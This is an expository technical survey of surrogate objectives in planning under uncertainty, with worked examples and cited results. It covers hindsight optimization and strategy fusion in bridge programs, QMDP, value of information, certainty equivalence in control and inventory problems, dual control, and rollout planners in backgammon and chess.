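When no policy is certain to succeed, drawing outcomes independently at each step can make the planner wait forever, because waiting leaves more chances of a successful draw. Suppose an agent must jump across a gap. A jump succeeds with probability 0.5 and is otherwise fatal, but waiting carries no penalty. With a ten-step horizon, jumping now scores 0.5. If the agent waits, nine steps remain, and a jump on at least one of them would succeed in 1 − 0.5⁹ ≈ 99.8% of futures. The planner assumes it will know which jump would succeed, so it waits. If the horizon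 moves forward with each step, the planner faces the same comparison every time and never jumps.

### Card games and strategy fusion

Many card-game programs deal the other players' unseen cards at random, in ways that fit the play so far, and solve each deal as if all the cards were face up. They then play the card with the best average result. This method, called perfect information Monte Carlo search, is hindsight optimization with an opponent.

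Ginsberg (2001), in *GIB*, describes a bridge program that works this way and gives an example of how it goes wrong. The program must choose among four lines of play without knowing which opponent holds the queen of spades. Line A works if West has the queen and line B works if East has it, so each scores one half. Line C postpones the guess, and line D works wherever the queen is. The program scores both C and D as certain and picks one of them at random, although only D is safe. Because it tends to postpone decisions, the program sometimes gathers useful information, but only by accident.

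Frank and Basin called this error strategy fusion in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996). The search combines a separate strategy for each possible deal into one that no player could follow. They identified a second error, non-locality, in which the search ignores what an opponent's earlier choices reveal. If an opponent who knows the cards passes up a move that would win in one deal, the player can infer that the actual deal is a different one.

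Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling*, explain that strategy fusion causes a wrong move only if some part of the game requires different choices in deals that the player can't tell apart, and if another move is truly better. If the agent at the two doors could neither take 7 nor buy a clue, overestimating the value of guessing would do no harm.

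These conditions help explain why the programs play well despite the error. In Ginsberg's tests, GIB solved 100 of 180 instructional bridge problems, while an established commercial program solved 33. Most of GIB's mistakes came from failing to combine several chances, as line D does. At an invitational event in 1998, GIB finished twelfth in a field of 34 of the world's best card players. But the method can be improved on problems where hidden information matters. In *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, Frank and colleagues (1998) found that Monte Carlo sampling solved 66% of a large set of bridge problems, while a search designed to reduce strategy fusion solved over 95%.

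To find out which games suit the method, Long and colleagues generated artificial games and compared its play with optimal play. It did worst when the last move often decided the result, because the search then evaluates earlier moves as if the last one could correct everything. It did better when play revealed hidden information quickly. In skat and hearts, the result is usually settled before the last choice, and every card played reduces the number of possible deals. In artificial games with similar properties, the method lost only about 0.1 points per game against optimal play, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

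Kuhn poker, a version of poker with three cards, is different because no cards are revealed until the end. The method matched the optimal result against an optimal opponent. But as second player, it lost 0.166 bets per game to an opponent who exploited its mistakes, while optimal play in that seat wins 0.056. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) measures the same properties in a digital card game and combines this kind of search with neural networks.

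A more direct remedy is to build one search tree for all the possible deals. *MAPLE* (2026) describes this method in information set Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation uses a different deal, but all of them update the same tree. Situations that look the same to the player share a node. In the two-door example, the tree has a single node for standing inside the room without a clue. Opening the left door from that node succeeds in half the simulations, so its average is 5, as is the right door's. The clue leads to two nodes, one for each answer, and the player can choose a different door at each. Enough simulations therefore give the true values of 5 and 9. The shared tree reduces strategy fusion but does not by itself account for the information in an opponent's choices.

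### QMDP and hidden states

Robots often have to act without knowing their exact state. A planner can represent what it knows as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Since planning over beliefs is expensive, Littman and colleagues introduced a shortcut in 1995 called QMDP. It first solves the problem as if the state were always visible, which gives a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action in each state. It then averages these values over the belief *b* and chooses

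$$\arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a).$$

QMDP in effect assumes that the planner will see the state from the next step onwards. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) points out that QMDP therefore ignores any benefit from gathering information. QMDP is less optimistic than hindsight optimization because it still treats future chance events as unknown, so its values lie between the true values and the hindsight values.

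*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that resembles the two doors. The agent is in one of two states with equal probability and earns 1 for guessing correctly which one. It can also wait, which reveals nothing and switches the state with probability 0.2. The best policy is to guess at once, for an expected value of 0.5. QMDP assumes that the agent will see the state after waiting, so with a discount factor of 0.95 it values waiting at 0.95. Waiting leaves the belief unchanged, so the planner keeps waiting and never guesses.

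Revealing the state later makes the estimate less optimistic. If the agent learns its state one step late, the state is still the same with probability 0.8, and waiting scores 0.76. With a two-step delay, the score falls to 0.61, still above the correct 0.5. Krale and colleagues introduced this two-step version, along with more elaborate versions that give the correct value here. They use these values as upper bounds that help an exact solver discard poor options. In a small maintenance problem, the two-step version cut the solver's running time from 616 to 106 seconds. The new bounds remain loose in some problems. In a standard problem where an agent can listen for a tiger before choosing between two doors, the true value is 19.4, the one-step bound is 87.2 and the best new bound is 40.5.

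QMDP does little harm when useful observations arrive whatever the agent does, because the agent then doesn't need to seek them out. It is still used in practice. *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026) uses a variant to choose physical prompts for people learning a movement skill. The variant draws one state from the belief and takes the best action for that state.

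### The value of perfect information

The gap between the hindsight value and the true value is the expected value of perfect information:

$$\text{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}_F\,[\max_p R(p,F)] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_F\,[R(\pi,F)].$$

The expected value of perfect information is the most that a planner who cares only about expected return should pay to learn the whole future. Without a clue on sale, the agent at the two doors can expect at most 7, while an agent who knew the prize's location would get 10. The information is worth 3, so buying it for 1 leaves a gain of 2. A planner that uses only hindsight values misses this gain because it compares the 9 from buying the clue with the hindsight value of 10, instead of with the 7 it can expect without the clue.

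The hindsight value is too high to guide action reliably, but its upward bias makes it useful as an upper bound. If a policy earns 8.5 on average in simulation and the hindsight value is 10, no other policy can beat that policy by more than 1.5, apart from sampling error. The designer can work this out without knowing the best policy.

*Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* (2024) uses such a bound in choosing which uncertain quantities are worth paying to observe. Treating every observation as free gives an upper bound on the best result, and paying for all of them gives a lower bound. The algorithm can discard a group of options when the group's upper bound is below the value of a solution already found.

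The bound is of little use when luck plays a large part. If an agent earns 1 for each of 100 coin tosses it predicts correctly, the true value is 50 and the hindsight value is 100, and no policy can close that gap. A tighter bound comes from letting the planner see the future but charging it for the advantage. *Weakly Time-Coupled Approximation of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this approach, in which the charge at each step is

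$$\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\,[\hat V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t],$$

the estimated value of the state that actually comes next minus its expected value beforehand.

These charges average out to zero for a policy that can't see the future, so they don't change its expected return. The best expected return with foresight, after the charges, is therefore still an upper bound on what such a policy can achieve. The bound is exact if the estimate *V̂* is exact. In the two-door example, opening the right door without the clue yields 10 and incurs a charge of 10 − 5 = 5, while opening the wrong one yields 0 and incurs a charge of 0 − 5 = −5, so guessing scores 5 in every future. After the clue, the prize is certain and opening the door incurs no charge, so buying the clue still scores 9.

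*Data-Driven Stochastic Control of Delayed Air-Conditioning Systems* (2026) uses such charges to find a lower limit on the cost of running an air conditioner. A designer can judge a controller by comparing its cost with this limit. The limit is strictly valid only if the expected value in each charge is exact, and the paper notes that its calculation adds some numerical error.

### Planners that take account of information

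*Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) calculates an optimistic upper bound on each action's value and a pessimistic lower bound that ignores future observations. If one action's lower bound exceeds every other action's upper bound, that action is optimal and the planner can stop. Otherwise, the planner restores the true observations in part of the problem and tries again, and the bounds become exact after finitely many rounds. In the two-door example, taking 7 has lower and upper bounds of 7 and 7, guessing has 5 and 10, and buying the clue has 4 and 9. These ranges overlap, so the planner can't yet choose. Restoring the true observations gives exact values of 7, 5 and 9, so buying the clue is best.

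Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, use the value of information to decide where a search should consider observations. At each belief, their method compares the best value the agent can achieve using the next observation with the best it can achieve ignoring it. It uses the observation only if the gain is more than a fraction κ of the value with the observation. The clue raises the value from 4 to 9, so the planner uses it unless κ is at least 5/9.

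Ignoring observations of little value keeps the search tree narrow, so the planner can search further ahead. If rewards are at most *R*<sub>max</sub>, the error in the value is at most κ*R*<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ)² for any horizon. For κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, this bound is 4*R*<sub>max</sub>, a fifth of the maximum return.

Laouar and colleagues tested a tree search based on this idea on three problems with many possible observations, including a game of tag with about 1.5 million. With 100 to 1,000 simulations per decision, it got a higher average reward than the standard search on all three. On one of them, even a search that ignored every future observation did better than the standard search, which had too little time to look ahead because it considered so many observations. The new method can still fail when information is valuable but the search rarely finds a way to use it, because it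 may keep ignoring observations that a good policy needs.

Plans can also include sensing if the model represents what the robot knows. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) represents each fact as known to be true, known to be false, or unknown. Looking into a cup then becomes two deterministic actions, one that leaves the robot knowing the cup is empty and one that leaves it knowing the cup isn't. The planner picks whichever result helps the plan, as in all-outcomes determinization, and replans if the robot sees something else. The plan is still too optimistic about what the robot will find. But if a later action requires the robot to know that the cup is empty, every plan that uses this action has to include looking first.

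## Planning on average values in control and operations

Hindsight optimization makes a plan for each sampled future and averages the results. Control engineers and operations researchers often do the averaging first. They replace each uncertain quantity, such as next week's demand or the next gust of wind, with its mean, and then make a single plan for this average future $\bar F$. The planner's surrogate objective is then

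$$\max_p R(p,\bar F).$$

Planning on average values is also a form of determinization, but the average outcome may be impossible, like rolling 3.5 with a die, whereas FF-Replan's deterministic models contain outcomes that can happen. Planning on averages still gives exactly the right decision in one important class of problems.

### A case where nothing is lost

Suppose the state is a single number *x*, the action is a number *u*, and the next state is *ax* + *bu* + *w*. The noise *w* has mean zero and variance σ², whatever the controller does. The penalty at each step is *qx*² + *ru*², with *q* and *r* positive, so the controller should keep the state near zero without using large actions.

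Assume that the lowest expected cost from the next state *x′* onwards has the form *px′*² + *c*. This is true at the last step, where *p* = *q* and *c* = 0. The expected cost of action *u* is then

$$qx^2 + ru^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[p(ax+bu+w)^2\right] + c = qx^2 + ru^2 + p(ax+bu)^2 + p\sigma^2 + c,$$

because the cross term 2*p*(*ax* + *bu*)*w* averages to zero. The noise only adds the constant *p*σ², so the best action is the same as without noise:

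$$u = -\frac{pab}{r+pb^2}\,x.$$

Substituting this action back in gives a new constant times *x*², plus another constant. The first constant doesn't depend on σ, so the same argument applies to every earlier step.

For example, let *a*, *b*, *p* and *r* all be 1 and let the state be 10. Without noise, the best action is −5, and the total cost of the action and the next state is 50. Noise with a variance of 9 raises the average cost to 59 but doesn't change the best action.

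QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* credits this result to Herbert Simon (1956), who named it certainty equivalence, and Henri Theil (1957). If the noise has a nonzero mean, the controller plans with that mean. In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, Hansen and Sargent describe the general method as optimizing as if the future were known, then substituting the best forecasts for the unknown values.

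The controller still has to observe each new state and apply the formula to it, because a fixed list of actions computed at the start would never correct for the noise.

### Small noise in smooth problems

Few real systems are exactly linear, but model predictive control, the replanning loop described earlier, often works well even though it usually ignores noise. Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) give a reason in *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty*. When the noise has a small standard deviation σ, the error in the controller's action is at most proportional to σ², and its planning loss is at most proportional to σ⁴. If both grow at these rates, doubling σ multiplies the action error by 4 and the loss by 16.

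A one-step example shows where the fourth power comes from. Suppose action *u* has cost *u*² − 2*uw*², where *w* has mean zero and variance σ². A planner that sets *w* to zero chooses *u* = 0, which has cost 0. The true expected cost is *u*² − 2*u*σ², which reaches its minimum of −σ⁴ at *u* = σ². With σ = 0.1, the action is off by 0.01 but the loss is only 0.0001, because a smooth cost curve is nearly flat around its minimum.

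The theorem requires the costs and the system's response to be smooth, without jumps or kinks, and allows no hard limits on states or actions. The noise must be bounded, average zero and be independent from step to step. Every step must have a single best action, with the cost curving upwards around it. Messerer and colleagues also let the controller plan to a fixed deadline, so that a moving horizon would not add a further loss.

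A test of the result used an unstable system with one state variable and ten decisions. At each step the noise was +σ or −σ with equal probability, so the exact optimum could be computed from all 1,024 possible noise sequences. The cost included a steep penalty for letting the state fall below −0.1. For small σ, the action error and the loss grew as predicted. At about σ = 0.1, they stopped following the prediction for larger starting states, because the noise could then carry the state into the penalized region.

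*Experiments with Tractable Feedback in Robotic Planning under Uncertainty* (Mohamed, Chakravorty and Shell, 2020) traces the fourth-order result to work by Wendell Fleming in 1971. Fleming assumed that the controller had the best noise-free action for every state, which was impractical to compute. Model predictive control avoids this by computing the action only for the states that occur. Mohamed and colleagues also found that a robot could avoid much of this computation by correcting small deviations with a simple linear rule and replanning only after larger ones. In a sample navigation task, the robot moved almost exactly as if it had replanned at every step.

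### A stock order with lopsided costs

A shop must order stock before it knows the demand, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. Each unit costs 1 and sells for 5, and unsold units are worthless. A planner that assumes demand will be exactly the average of 50 orders 50 units and expects a profit of 250 − 50 = 200.

The shop can't sell more than it ordered, so high demand doesn't make up for low demand. With an order of 50, average sales are only 37.5 units, and the average profit is 5 × 37.5 − 50 = 137.5.

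One more unit is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it, times 5, exceeds its cost of 1. The best order is therefore 80 units, which demand exceeds with probability 1/5. Average sales are then 48 units and the average profit is 5 × 48 − 80 = 160.

| Order | Profit if demand were 50 | True average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 137.5 |
| 80 | 170 | 160 |

The gap of 160 − 137.5 = 22.5 is the value of the stochastic solution, the term used by Birge (1982), in *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs*. If *R*(*q*, *D*) is the profit from ordering *q* when demand is *D*, and *q̄* is the best order for the average demand, then

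$$\text{VSS} = \max_q \mathbb{E}[R(q,D)] - \mathbb{E}[R(\bar q,D)].$$

This is the planning loss from using the mean, and it is also what a probabilistic model would be worth to the designer. Learning the actual demand in advance would raise the average profit from 160 to 200, so the expected value of perfect information is another 40.

The loss arises because ordering one unit too few forgoes a profit of 4, while ordering one too many wastes only 1. If the price were 2, both mistakes would cost 1, the best order would be 50, and planning on the mean would lose nothing.

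Reducing uncertainty lowers the loss much less here than in a smooth problem. If demand is uniform between 50 − *s* and 50 + *s*, the best order is 50 + 0.6*s* and the loss is 0.45*s*, so halving the uncertainty only halves the loss. The fourth-order result doesn't apply because profit has a kink where demand equals the order.

Rare extreme values can also make the mean a poor guide. The course notes *Certainty equivalence* include a problem in which the planner must choose −1 or +1. In one version, the uncertain quantity is −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01. Its mean is 0, a value it never takes. Planning on this mean leads to a cost of 2.96, compared with 1 for the best choice.

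### When a model of the noise pays

The value of the stochastic solution can be small in practice. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control of Charging Energy Hubs with Conformal Prediction* (2025), a controller planned a day ahead in 15-minute steps. Over 280 days, modelling the uncertainty reduced the average cost by only 0.8% compared with using single forecasts. The stochastic controller was still fast enough to use, averaging about 0.74 minutes of total computing time per episode.

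A probabilistic model can even make decisions worse if the planner must estimate it from a few samples. Keehan, Philpott and Anderson (2025), in *On the Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Dynamic Programming and Model Predictive Control*, studied a merchant who sells from a fixed stock at a price that changes randomly. Unsold stock costs money to store, and each additional unit costs more to store than the last.

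Suppose the merchant has seen two prices, 1 and 9, and today's price is 5. A planner that uses the mean of 5 calculates no gain from waiting and sells everything. A planner that gives each sampled price a probability of 1/2 expects to gain 2 per unit from waiting, so it stores units until the cost of storing one more reaches 2. If a price of 9 is in fact very rare, this planner pays to store stock while waiting for it.

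Keehan and colleagues simulated both planners with different price distributions, all with a mean of 1:

| Price distribution | Numbers of samples at which planning on the mean did better |
|---|---|
| Triangular, low prices rare | None |
| Triangular, high prices rare | Up to 4 |
| Exponential | Up to 10 |
| Lognormal, very high prices possible | Up to 50 |

Planning on the mean did well when a small sample could include a misleadingly high price. For exponential prices, Keehan and colleagues proved that the sample-based planner's expected losses grow without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, for any fixed sample size of two or more. The mean-based planner's results stay bounded.

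They also distinguish uncertain prices from uncertain supplies. In problems like the merchant's, planning on the true mean price gives a cautious forecast. The merchant can sell more when the price turns out high, so the actual result is on average at least as good as the plan predicted. In a power system with a reservoir, the forecast is too optimistic because a dry period raises costs by more than a wet one lowers them. A probabilistic model is therefore more likely to be worthwhile in the reservoir problem, even when data are scarce.

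### Plans that sit at the limit

Suppose a tank holds 100 litres and the operator wants it as full as possible. The final level is equally likely to be 5 litres above or below the target. Planning on the mean sets the target at 100, so the tank overflows half the time. Replanning more often doesn't help if every new plan sets the target at 100 again.

A target of 95 litres would prevent every overflow. Robust model predictive control uses such margins, which give reliable protection only if the disturbances stay within the assumed bounds. Stochastic versions instead allow a small probability of breaking the limit. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a cap on the risk at each step doesn't guarantee the same risk over a whole run. If each step independently has a 5% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 20 steps is 64%.

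Averages are especially misleading when an action either works completely or fails. Suppose a state grows by 25% per step, must stay between −10 and 10, and is now 9. Without intervention, it will be 11.25 at the next step. The controller sends its commands over a network that loses half of them, so a planner using averages assumes that each command has half its effect. To bring the average next state to zero, it sends −22.5. The state then becomes −11.25 if the command arrives and 11.25 if it doesn't, so it leaves the permitted range either way.

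A planner that assumed every command would arrive would send −11.25 and bring the state to zero half the time. Trodden and Li (2026) proved a general version of this comparison in *When expectation fails*. They call a state feasible if the controller can find a plan that satisfies all its limits. If commands arrive with probability *ν*, a controller that ignores losses and starts from a feasible state will be in a feasible state at the next step with probability at least *ν*. A controller that applies the limits to the average state may be certain to move from a feasible state to an infeasible one, even if its objective also penalizes variance.

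Trodden and Li found such states in a system with two state variables, where 70% of commands arrived and the controller planned five steps ahead. The states occurred when commands were limited to a size of 5, but not when the limit was 1.5. The optimistic controller's guarantee also weakens over time, since a probability of 0.7 per step guarantees only a 2.8% chance of staying feasible for ten steps in a row.

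Looking further ahead can also raise the planned cost. With the tighter command limit, extending the horizon from five to six steps raised the planned cost for one starting state from 108 to 159, because the variance had more time to grow. The optimistic controller's planned cost stayed at 9.04, but that controller plans as if no commands will be lost.

### Parameters the planner never tests

So far the planner has known how the system responds to its actions. If it has to learn this, planning as if its current estimates were correct can keep it from learning.

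Suppose the state *x* is 10 and an action *u* changes it to *x* + *bu*, where *b* is an unknown constant, equally likely to be 1 or −1. The loss is the squared state after each of two steps, added together, plus a negligible penalty for acting. A planner that replaces *b* with its mean, zero, predicts that no action will have any effect, so it does nothing and its total loss is 200. A test action of 0.1 would move the state to 10.1 or 9.9 and reveal *b*, and the next action could then bring the state to zero. The expected loss of this plan is 100.01.

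The planner that does nothing also learns nothing, so with more steps it would repeat the mistake indefinitely. Accounting for the uncertainty without planning to reduce it doesn't solve the problem. If *b* has mean *b̄* and variance *v*, the expected squared next state is

$$(x+\bar b u)^2 + vu^2.$$

The second term favours small actions. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out that this caution can stop learning entirely.

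The control theorist Alexander Feldbaum called the broader task dual control, because the controller must both steer the system and probe it to improve later decisions. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains that probing has no value in the standard linear problem with known parameters, because the controller's actions change the state but not how accurately it can be estimated.

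The same weakness appears when the parameters are known but the state is hidden and the planner treats its best estimate as the true state. In *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) proved that the loss is small if the expected estimation error is always small and the costs and transitions vary smoothly with the state. For a single decision, if the cost changes by at most *L* per unit of state and the expected error is at most η, the loss is at most 2*L*η. But they note that such a planner never incurs a cost for a measurement that would reveal the state, because it treats its estimate as exact.

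In *Learning to bid and bundle*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated an online florist that bids for search advertisements. Without a bid, the florist still gets some visitors but learns nothing about how customers respond to paid listings. In one test, bidding was effective, but the florist initially gave this a probability of only 2%. A planner using point estimates never placed a bid and lost more than half of the attainable revenue every season.

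Mohammadi's alternative, posterior sampling, draws one possible market at random according to its current probability and acts as if that market were the real one. On average, the florist first bid after 50 seasons with one draw per season, as a 2% chance per draw implies, and after about three seasons with a new draw in every period.

Across the ordinary test markets, the planner that made a new draw every period lost an average of $33.6 over 500 seasons compared with a fully informed seller, while the planner that used point estimates lost $74.0. In strong markets, the first planner lost $25 and the second lost $11, because the second planner's normal bids already produced the data it needed. The planner that drew only once per season did worst on average, losing $109.4.

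Deliberate experiments become less useful as data accumulate. In *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026), the best controller against worst-case disturbances and parameters adds randomness to its actions while it has too little data, then switches to certainty equivalence. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) cites a related result for linear systems with quadratic costs. If the initial estimates are good enough to keep the system stable, the total extra cost of learning with certainty equivalence over *T* steps grows in proportion to √*T*, so the average extra cost per step approaches zero.

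## Rollouts with a simple base policy

Planning on averages or on known futures simplifies chance. A rollout planner can keep the true probabilities, because it simplifies its own later decisions instead, leaving them all to a base policy. This can be a rule of thumb, a trained neural network or even random choice. In each state, the planner does the following:

1. For every available action, it simulates taking that action and then following the base policy until the task ends.
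2. It repeats each simulation with fresh chance outcomes and averages the returns.
3. It takes the action with the highest average, observes the new state and starts again.

Galperin (1994) presented rollouts as a way to improve a backgammon program's decisions while it plays. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 2025; first published in 1996) gives the general algorithm. The planner needs a simulator and the base policy's decisions, but it doesn't need to know how the base policy makes them. With 20 actions, 1,000 simulations of each and 30 steps per simulation, one decision takes 600,000 simulated steps. A full search to the same depth would examine about 10<sup>39</sup> action sequences, even if no outcomes were random.

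If μ is the base policy, the surrogate value of an action is

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\mu}(s').$$

This is the value of choosing well once and following the base policy ever after.

### Why rollouts never do worse than the base policy

Suppose the planner knows these surrogate values exactly. The base policy's choice is among the actions the planner compares, so the best surrogate value in any state is at least *V*<sup>μ</sup>(*s*). An agent that makes one rollout decision and then follows the base policy therefore does at least as well as the base policy alone.

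If the agent hands over one step later, it makes another rollout decision in the state where it would have handed over. That decision is again worth at least as much as following the base policy from there, so postponing the handover never lowers the expected return. With a deadline or a discount, the expected return converges to the value of making every decision by rollout as the handover is postponed further, so that value is at least *V*<sup>μ</sup>(*s*) in every state.

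The same argument shows that the planner does at least as well as it forecasts, because it makes many good decisions and the forecast includes only one. Hindsight planners, by contrast, make forecasts that are too high.

The guarantee weakens when the number of simulations is limited. If every estimate is within ε of the exact surrogate value, the planner does at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the base policy, as with errors from a cutoff.

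### A good move that random play spoils

The guarantee is relative to the base policy, which may be far from optimal. Suppose move A leads to a later choice between +10 and −10, and move B gives 3. The optimal planner chooses A, then +10. A rollout planner with a random base policy evaluates A as if the later choice were random, so it scores A at 0 and chooses B. Its planning loss is 7, but its payoff of 3 is still better than the base policy's average of 1.5.

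More simulations make the right choice less likely, because they give a more accurate estimate of the wrong quantity. With a single simulation of A, the result is +10 half the time, and the planner then chooses A by luck. With 10 simulations, the average for A exceeds 3 about 17% of the time, and with 100 simulations about 0.1% of the time.

A better base policy helps, even if it isn't very good. If it picks +10 with probability *p*, A scores 20*p* − 10, which exceeds 3 when *p* is above 0.65. The planner can also search over its next two moves before random play begins, in which case A scores 10.

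Another remedy is to use the rollout planner itself as the base policy for a second round of rollouts. The first planner would choose +10 after A, so the second scores A correctly. Repeating this is called policy iteration, and with exact values it reaches an optimal policy in any discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions. But nesting simulations multiplies the computation. If an ordinary rollout decision takes 600,000 simulated steps and each of those steps needs its own rollout decision, the total is 360 billion steps.

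### Tree search and traps

UCT, the tree search method described earlier, also corrects the error because it adjusts its choice of later moves as results come in. In the example, it soon favors +10 and tries −10 less and less often. If 5 of 100 simulations through A take −10, the average for A is 9, and it approaches 10 as the search continues. In two-player games, the averages likewise approach the minimax values.

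In the worst case, the time this takes grows more than exponentially with the depth of the tree. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied a common cause of delay in chess. They call it a trap, meaning a move that lets the opponent force a win within a few moves. A minimax search *k* + 1 plies deep detects a level-*k* trap.

Averaging hides traps for much the same reason that it hid the value of move A. Suppose a move allows 30 replies, one of which wins for the opponent while the others leave the game even. If a loss counts as −1, random replies give the move an average of about −0.03, although its true value is −1. UCT has to find the winning reply and then each later move that the win depends on.

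Traps turned out to be common. After 47 plies, roughly 12% of positions from 200 grandmaster games contained one of level 5 or less. Ramanujan and colleagues then gave UCT about as much search effort as minimax would need and compared its scores for the trap move and for the move it rated best:

| Level of trap | UCT's score for its best move | UCT's score for the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
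| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

In these four positions UCT ranked the trap below its preferred move, but at levels 5 and 7 the difference was tiny, and a less extreme mistake would be even harder to recognize. When the search started after the trap move and was allowed ten times minimax's effort, UCT succeeded at level 3. At level 5 the score stayed above −0.15, and at level 7 UCT found the win in only some runs. It spent nearly 70% of its time below the depth of the level-5 trap and nearly 95% below that of the level-7 trap.

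Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that this is why UCT did poorly at chess but well at Go, where such sudden losses are rare. Their UCT had no neural network to guide it. AlphaZero, which combines a similar search with a trained network, later beat the chess engine Stockfish.

### Backgammon and exploding blocks

Backgammon suits rollouts because the dice make deep search take a lot of computation, and a program can simulate the game perfectly. A typical position has about 20 possible moves, whose expected results often differ by only 0.01 points, so telling them apart takes 10,000 or more simulated games per move. Tesauro and Galperin ran the simulations in parallel on a supercomputer and stopped simulating moves that were clearly worse than the best one or too close to it to matter.

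They measured how many points each program lost per move, on average, in about 800 test positions:

| Base policy | Loss without rollouts | Loss with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Simple network with added noise | 0.0665 | 0.0175 |
| Simple network | 0.040 | 0.0124 |
| Simple network with extra features | 0.0291 | 0.0075 |
| Larger network, 10 hidden units | 0.0152 | 0.0032 |
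| TD-Gammon, 80 hidden units | 0.0120 | 0.0018 |

Rollouts reduced the loss by a factor of 2.5 for random play and 6.6 for TD-Gammon, a strong program that learned by playing against itself. The theory guarantees some improvement, but not a large one, and the size of these gains surprised Tesauro and Galperin. The base policy still mattered a great deal, since rollouts with random moves lost more than three times as much per move as the simple network did without rollouts.

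The two larger networks were too slow to play every simulated game to the end, so the planner stopped after 11 or 7 steps and used the network's estimate of the position as the value of the rest of the game. This introduced the network's errors but removed much of the noise from the dice. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move, more than either program lost.

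The grades came from rollouts by TD-Gammon, so the last row may overstate TD-Gammon's performance. Full games are better evidence of how well the weaker programs play. Against TD-Gammon without lookahead, the simple network lost 0.52 points per game on its own and 0.01 with rollouts.

Yoon and colleagues built a prototype that used FF-Replan as the base policy. It simulated each action, followed FF-Replan to the goal or a step limit, and averaged the plan lengths. On the 2006 version of exploding blocksworld, the prototype did significantly better than FF-Replan alone, though they give no figures. FF-Replan ignores explosions when it plans, but the simulations include them and so show which actions tend to end badly. In the climber problem, rollouts scored by the chance of success would favour calling for help, because FF-Replan uses the ladder once it is back.

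One step of lookahead is not enough if FF-Replan would undo the precaution. The robot in the earlier example can take a safe route of 50 steps or a risky route of 5 steps that succeeds 70% of the time. If it can turn back on the safe route, then after one step the shortest plan is to return and take the risky route. Rollouts therefore score both first moves at 0.7, and the planner does not favor the safe route.

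Rollouts would help a robot that was already 22 steps along the safe route. After one more step, it would be 27 steps from the goal if it kept going and 28 if it went back, so FF-Replan would continue to the goal. But the robot never gets that far with rollouts alone. Each round of policy iteration makes it continue from one step earlier, so it needs 23 rounds before it sets out on the safe route.

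### When random play ranks actions correctly

A random base policy often ranks actions correctly, despite the poor result in the +10/−10 example. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan tested this in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) on 155 deterministic problems based on Atari games, other video games and small grid worlds. The problems lasted 10 to 200 steps, and the researchers listed every state to compute exact values.

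Always taking the action with the highest value under random play was optimal in 104 of the 155 problems. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 problems, and that rule was optimal in 80 of them. It was optimal in only 24 of the 60 problems where PPO failed.

A correct ranking is of little use if the planner can't estimate it. Suppose a task has 10 steps with 3 actions per step, and one action sequence earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. Under random play, the right first action is worth 1/19,683 and the others are worth 0, so their exact values rank the actions correctly. But with 1,000 simulations per action, the planner will probably never reach the reward. More simulations would solve this problem, unlike the one in the +10/−10 example.

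Laidlaw and colleagues combine both difficulties in a measure they call the effective horizon, which is unrelated to the discount horizon 1/(1 − γ):

$$H = k + \log_A m.$$

Here *A* is the number of actions, *k* is the number of steps the planner searches exhaustively before random play begins, and *m* is the number of simulations it needs for each sequence of *k* actions. *H* is the smallest total over all choices of *k*. In the +10/−10 example, the planner needs *k* = 2.

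A simple learning algorithm based on this search needs about *T*²*A*<sup>*H*</sup> steps of experience for a task of length *T*. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, *H* is at most 10.2, which gives about 180 million steps, compared with a worst case of about 10<sup>25</sup>. This estimate is far too high, since PPO and another algorithm, DQN, needed less than 1.5 million. But across the problems that PPO solved, estimates based on *H* had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed.

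In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness to the problems by giving each action a 0.25 probability of being replaced by the previous one. In more than half of the problems, choosing the action with the highest value under random play still achieved a return at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible to the highest. In many others, it was enough to look two to five steps ahead before applying those values.

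Later work has found conditions under which random play always gives the right answer. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) proves that random play ranks positions correctly in a simple grid world with a reward only at the goal. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for deterministic tasks in which different actions never lead to the same state and the only reward is a fixed amount for success at the end.

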